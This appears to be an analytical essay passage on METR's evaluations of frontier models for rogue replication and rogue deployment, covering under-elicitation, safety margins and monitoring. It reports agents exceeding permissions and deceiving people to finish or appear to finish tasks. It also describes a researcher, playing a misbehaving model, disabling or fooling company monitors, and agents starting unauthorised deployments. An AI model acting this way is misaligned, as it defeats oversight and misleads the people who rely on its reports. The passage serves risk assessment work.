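METR's work on OpenAI's models is a partial example. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from rogue replication. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered the improvement in line with the trend. This supports the earlier judgement only weakly, because the confidence interval for the model's time horizon was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. The trend would also have looked normal if METR had under-elicited both models to the same degree.

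A declared safety margin rests partly on information from the developer. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading. An outside evaluator has few ways to verify such answers, so a margin that depends on them is only as reliable as the developer's account.

A retrospective check can also come too late. If another team finds a much better scaffold after a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, trying to beat the evaluators' score would be much more useful before release.

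### Wide gaps and narrow ones

The further an agent performs below the danger threshold, the more under-elicitation there can be before an inability argument fails. In 2023, METR's agents completed none of the tasks closest to replication, so a better prompt or an extra eight percentage points would not have changed the conclusion that they were far from replicating.

In the invented four-stage chain, suppose an agent has a measured success rate of 5% at each stage and its true rate is three times higher. Its chance of completing all four stages is still only about one in 2,000. For an agent measured at 20%, the same threefold error means a chance of about one in eight. Evaluators can therefore accept quite rough elicitation for the first agent but not for the second.

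A wide gap can close quickly, though, as the rise in AISI's replication scores between early 2023 and summer 2025 shows. Even if a developer is right that its current model is far from dangerous, it may still need to test the next one during training.

If the safety margin is narrow, a developer can put more effort into elicitation and see whether the score rises. METR suggests that if a developer's own team cannot get much greater capabilities out of a model in a month, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, or general progress with agents might soon make large gains easy. If the margin is still small after that month, the developer would do better to rely on safeguards than on the model's inability.

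A developer could reasonably object that no amount of testing can exclude every possible improvement, so a margin wide enough to cover them all would rule out inability arguments for any capable model, even a harmless one. METR's guidelines partly address this by limiting the improvements evaluators must consider to those that are plausible and reasonably predictable. That standard is workable when a mistake would be recoverable, but it is harder to defend for open-weight releases, because the weights can't be recalled if a single unexpected technique later makes the model dangerous.

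### How METR judged rogue deployments in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) drew on much broader evidence than a set of subtasks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR then considered whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it running.

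METR assessed the means using information from the companies, six benchmarks, public evidence of real-world performance and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It also considered the absence of events that would be expected if agents were more capable. It found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

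METR judged that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This fits these strengths and weaknesses, because starting a few unauthorised agents is largely software work, while hiding them from people looking for them requires stealth.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely exceeded their permissions or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

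METR also examined whether monitoring would catch a rogue deployment. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for them.

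METR's executive summary does not estimate how far the tests may have under-elicited the agents. Its evidence from company staff's own use of the agents is probably less vulnerable to under-elicitation than subtask scores are, because staff want good results and keep looking for better prompts and tools. But staff have little reason to make agents better at hiding from investigators, so ordinary use is least likely to have tested the weaknesses that support the reassuring half of METR's conclusion.

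METR says in its progress report that the breadth of its analysis and access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Broad evidence helps because a refusal or a faulty tool that spoils one benchmark is unlikely to also spoil company records and open-ended challenges. But the arrangement was weakened by letting companies leave the pilot without public notice before approving the release of their private information, and by letting them redact that information from the published report.

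METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026, which will give an early indication of whether METR's conclusion still holds.
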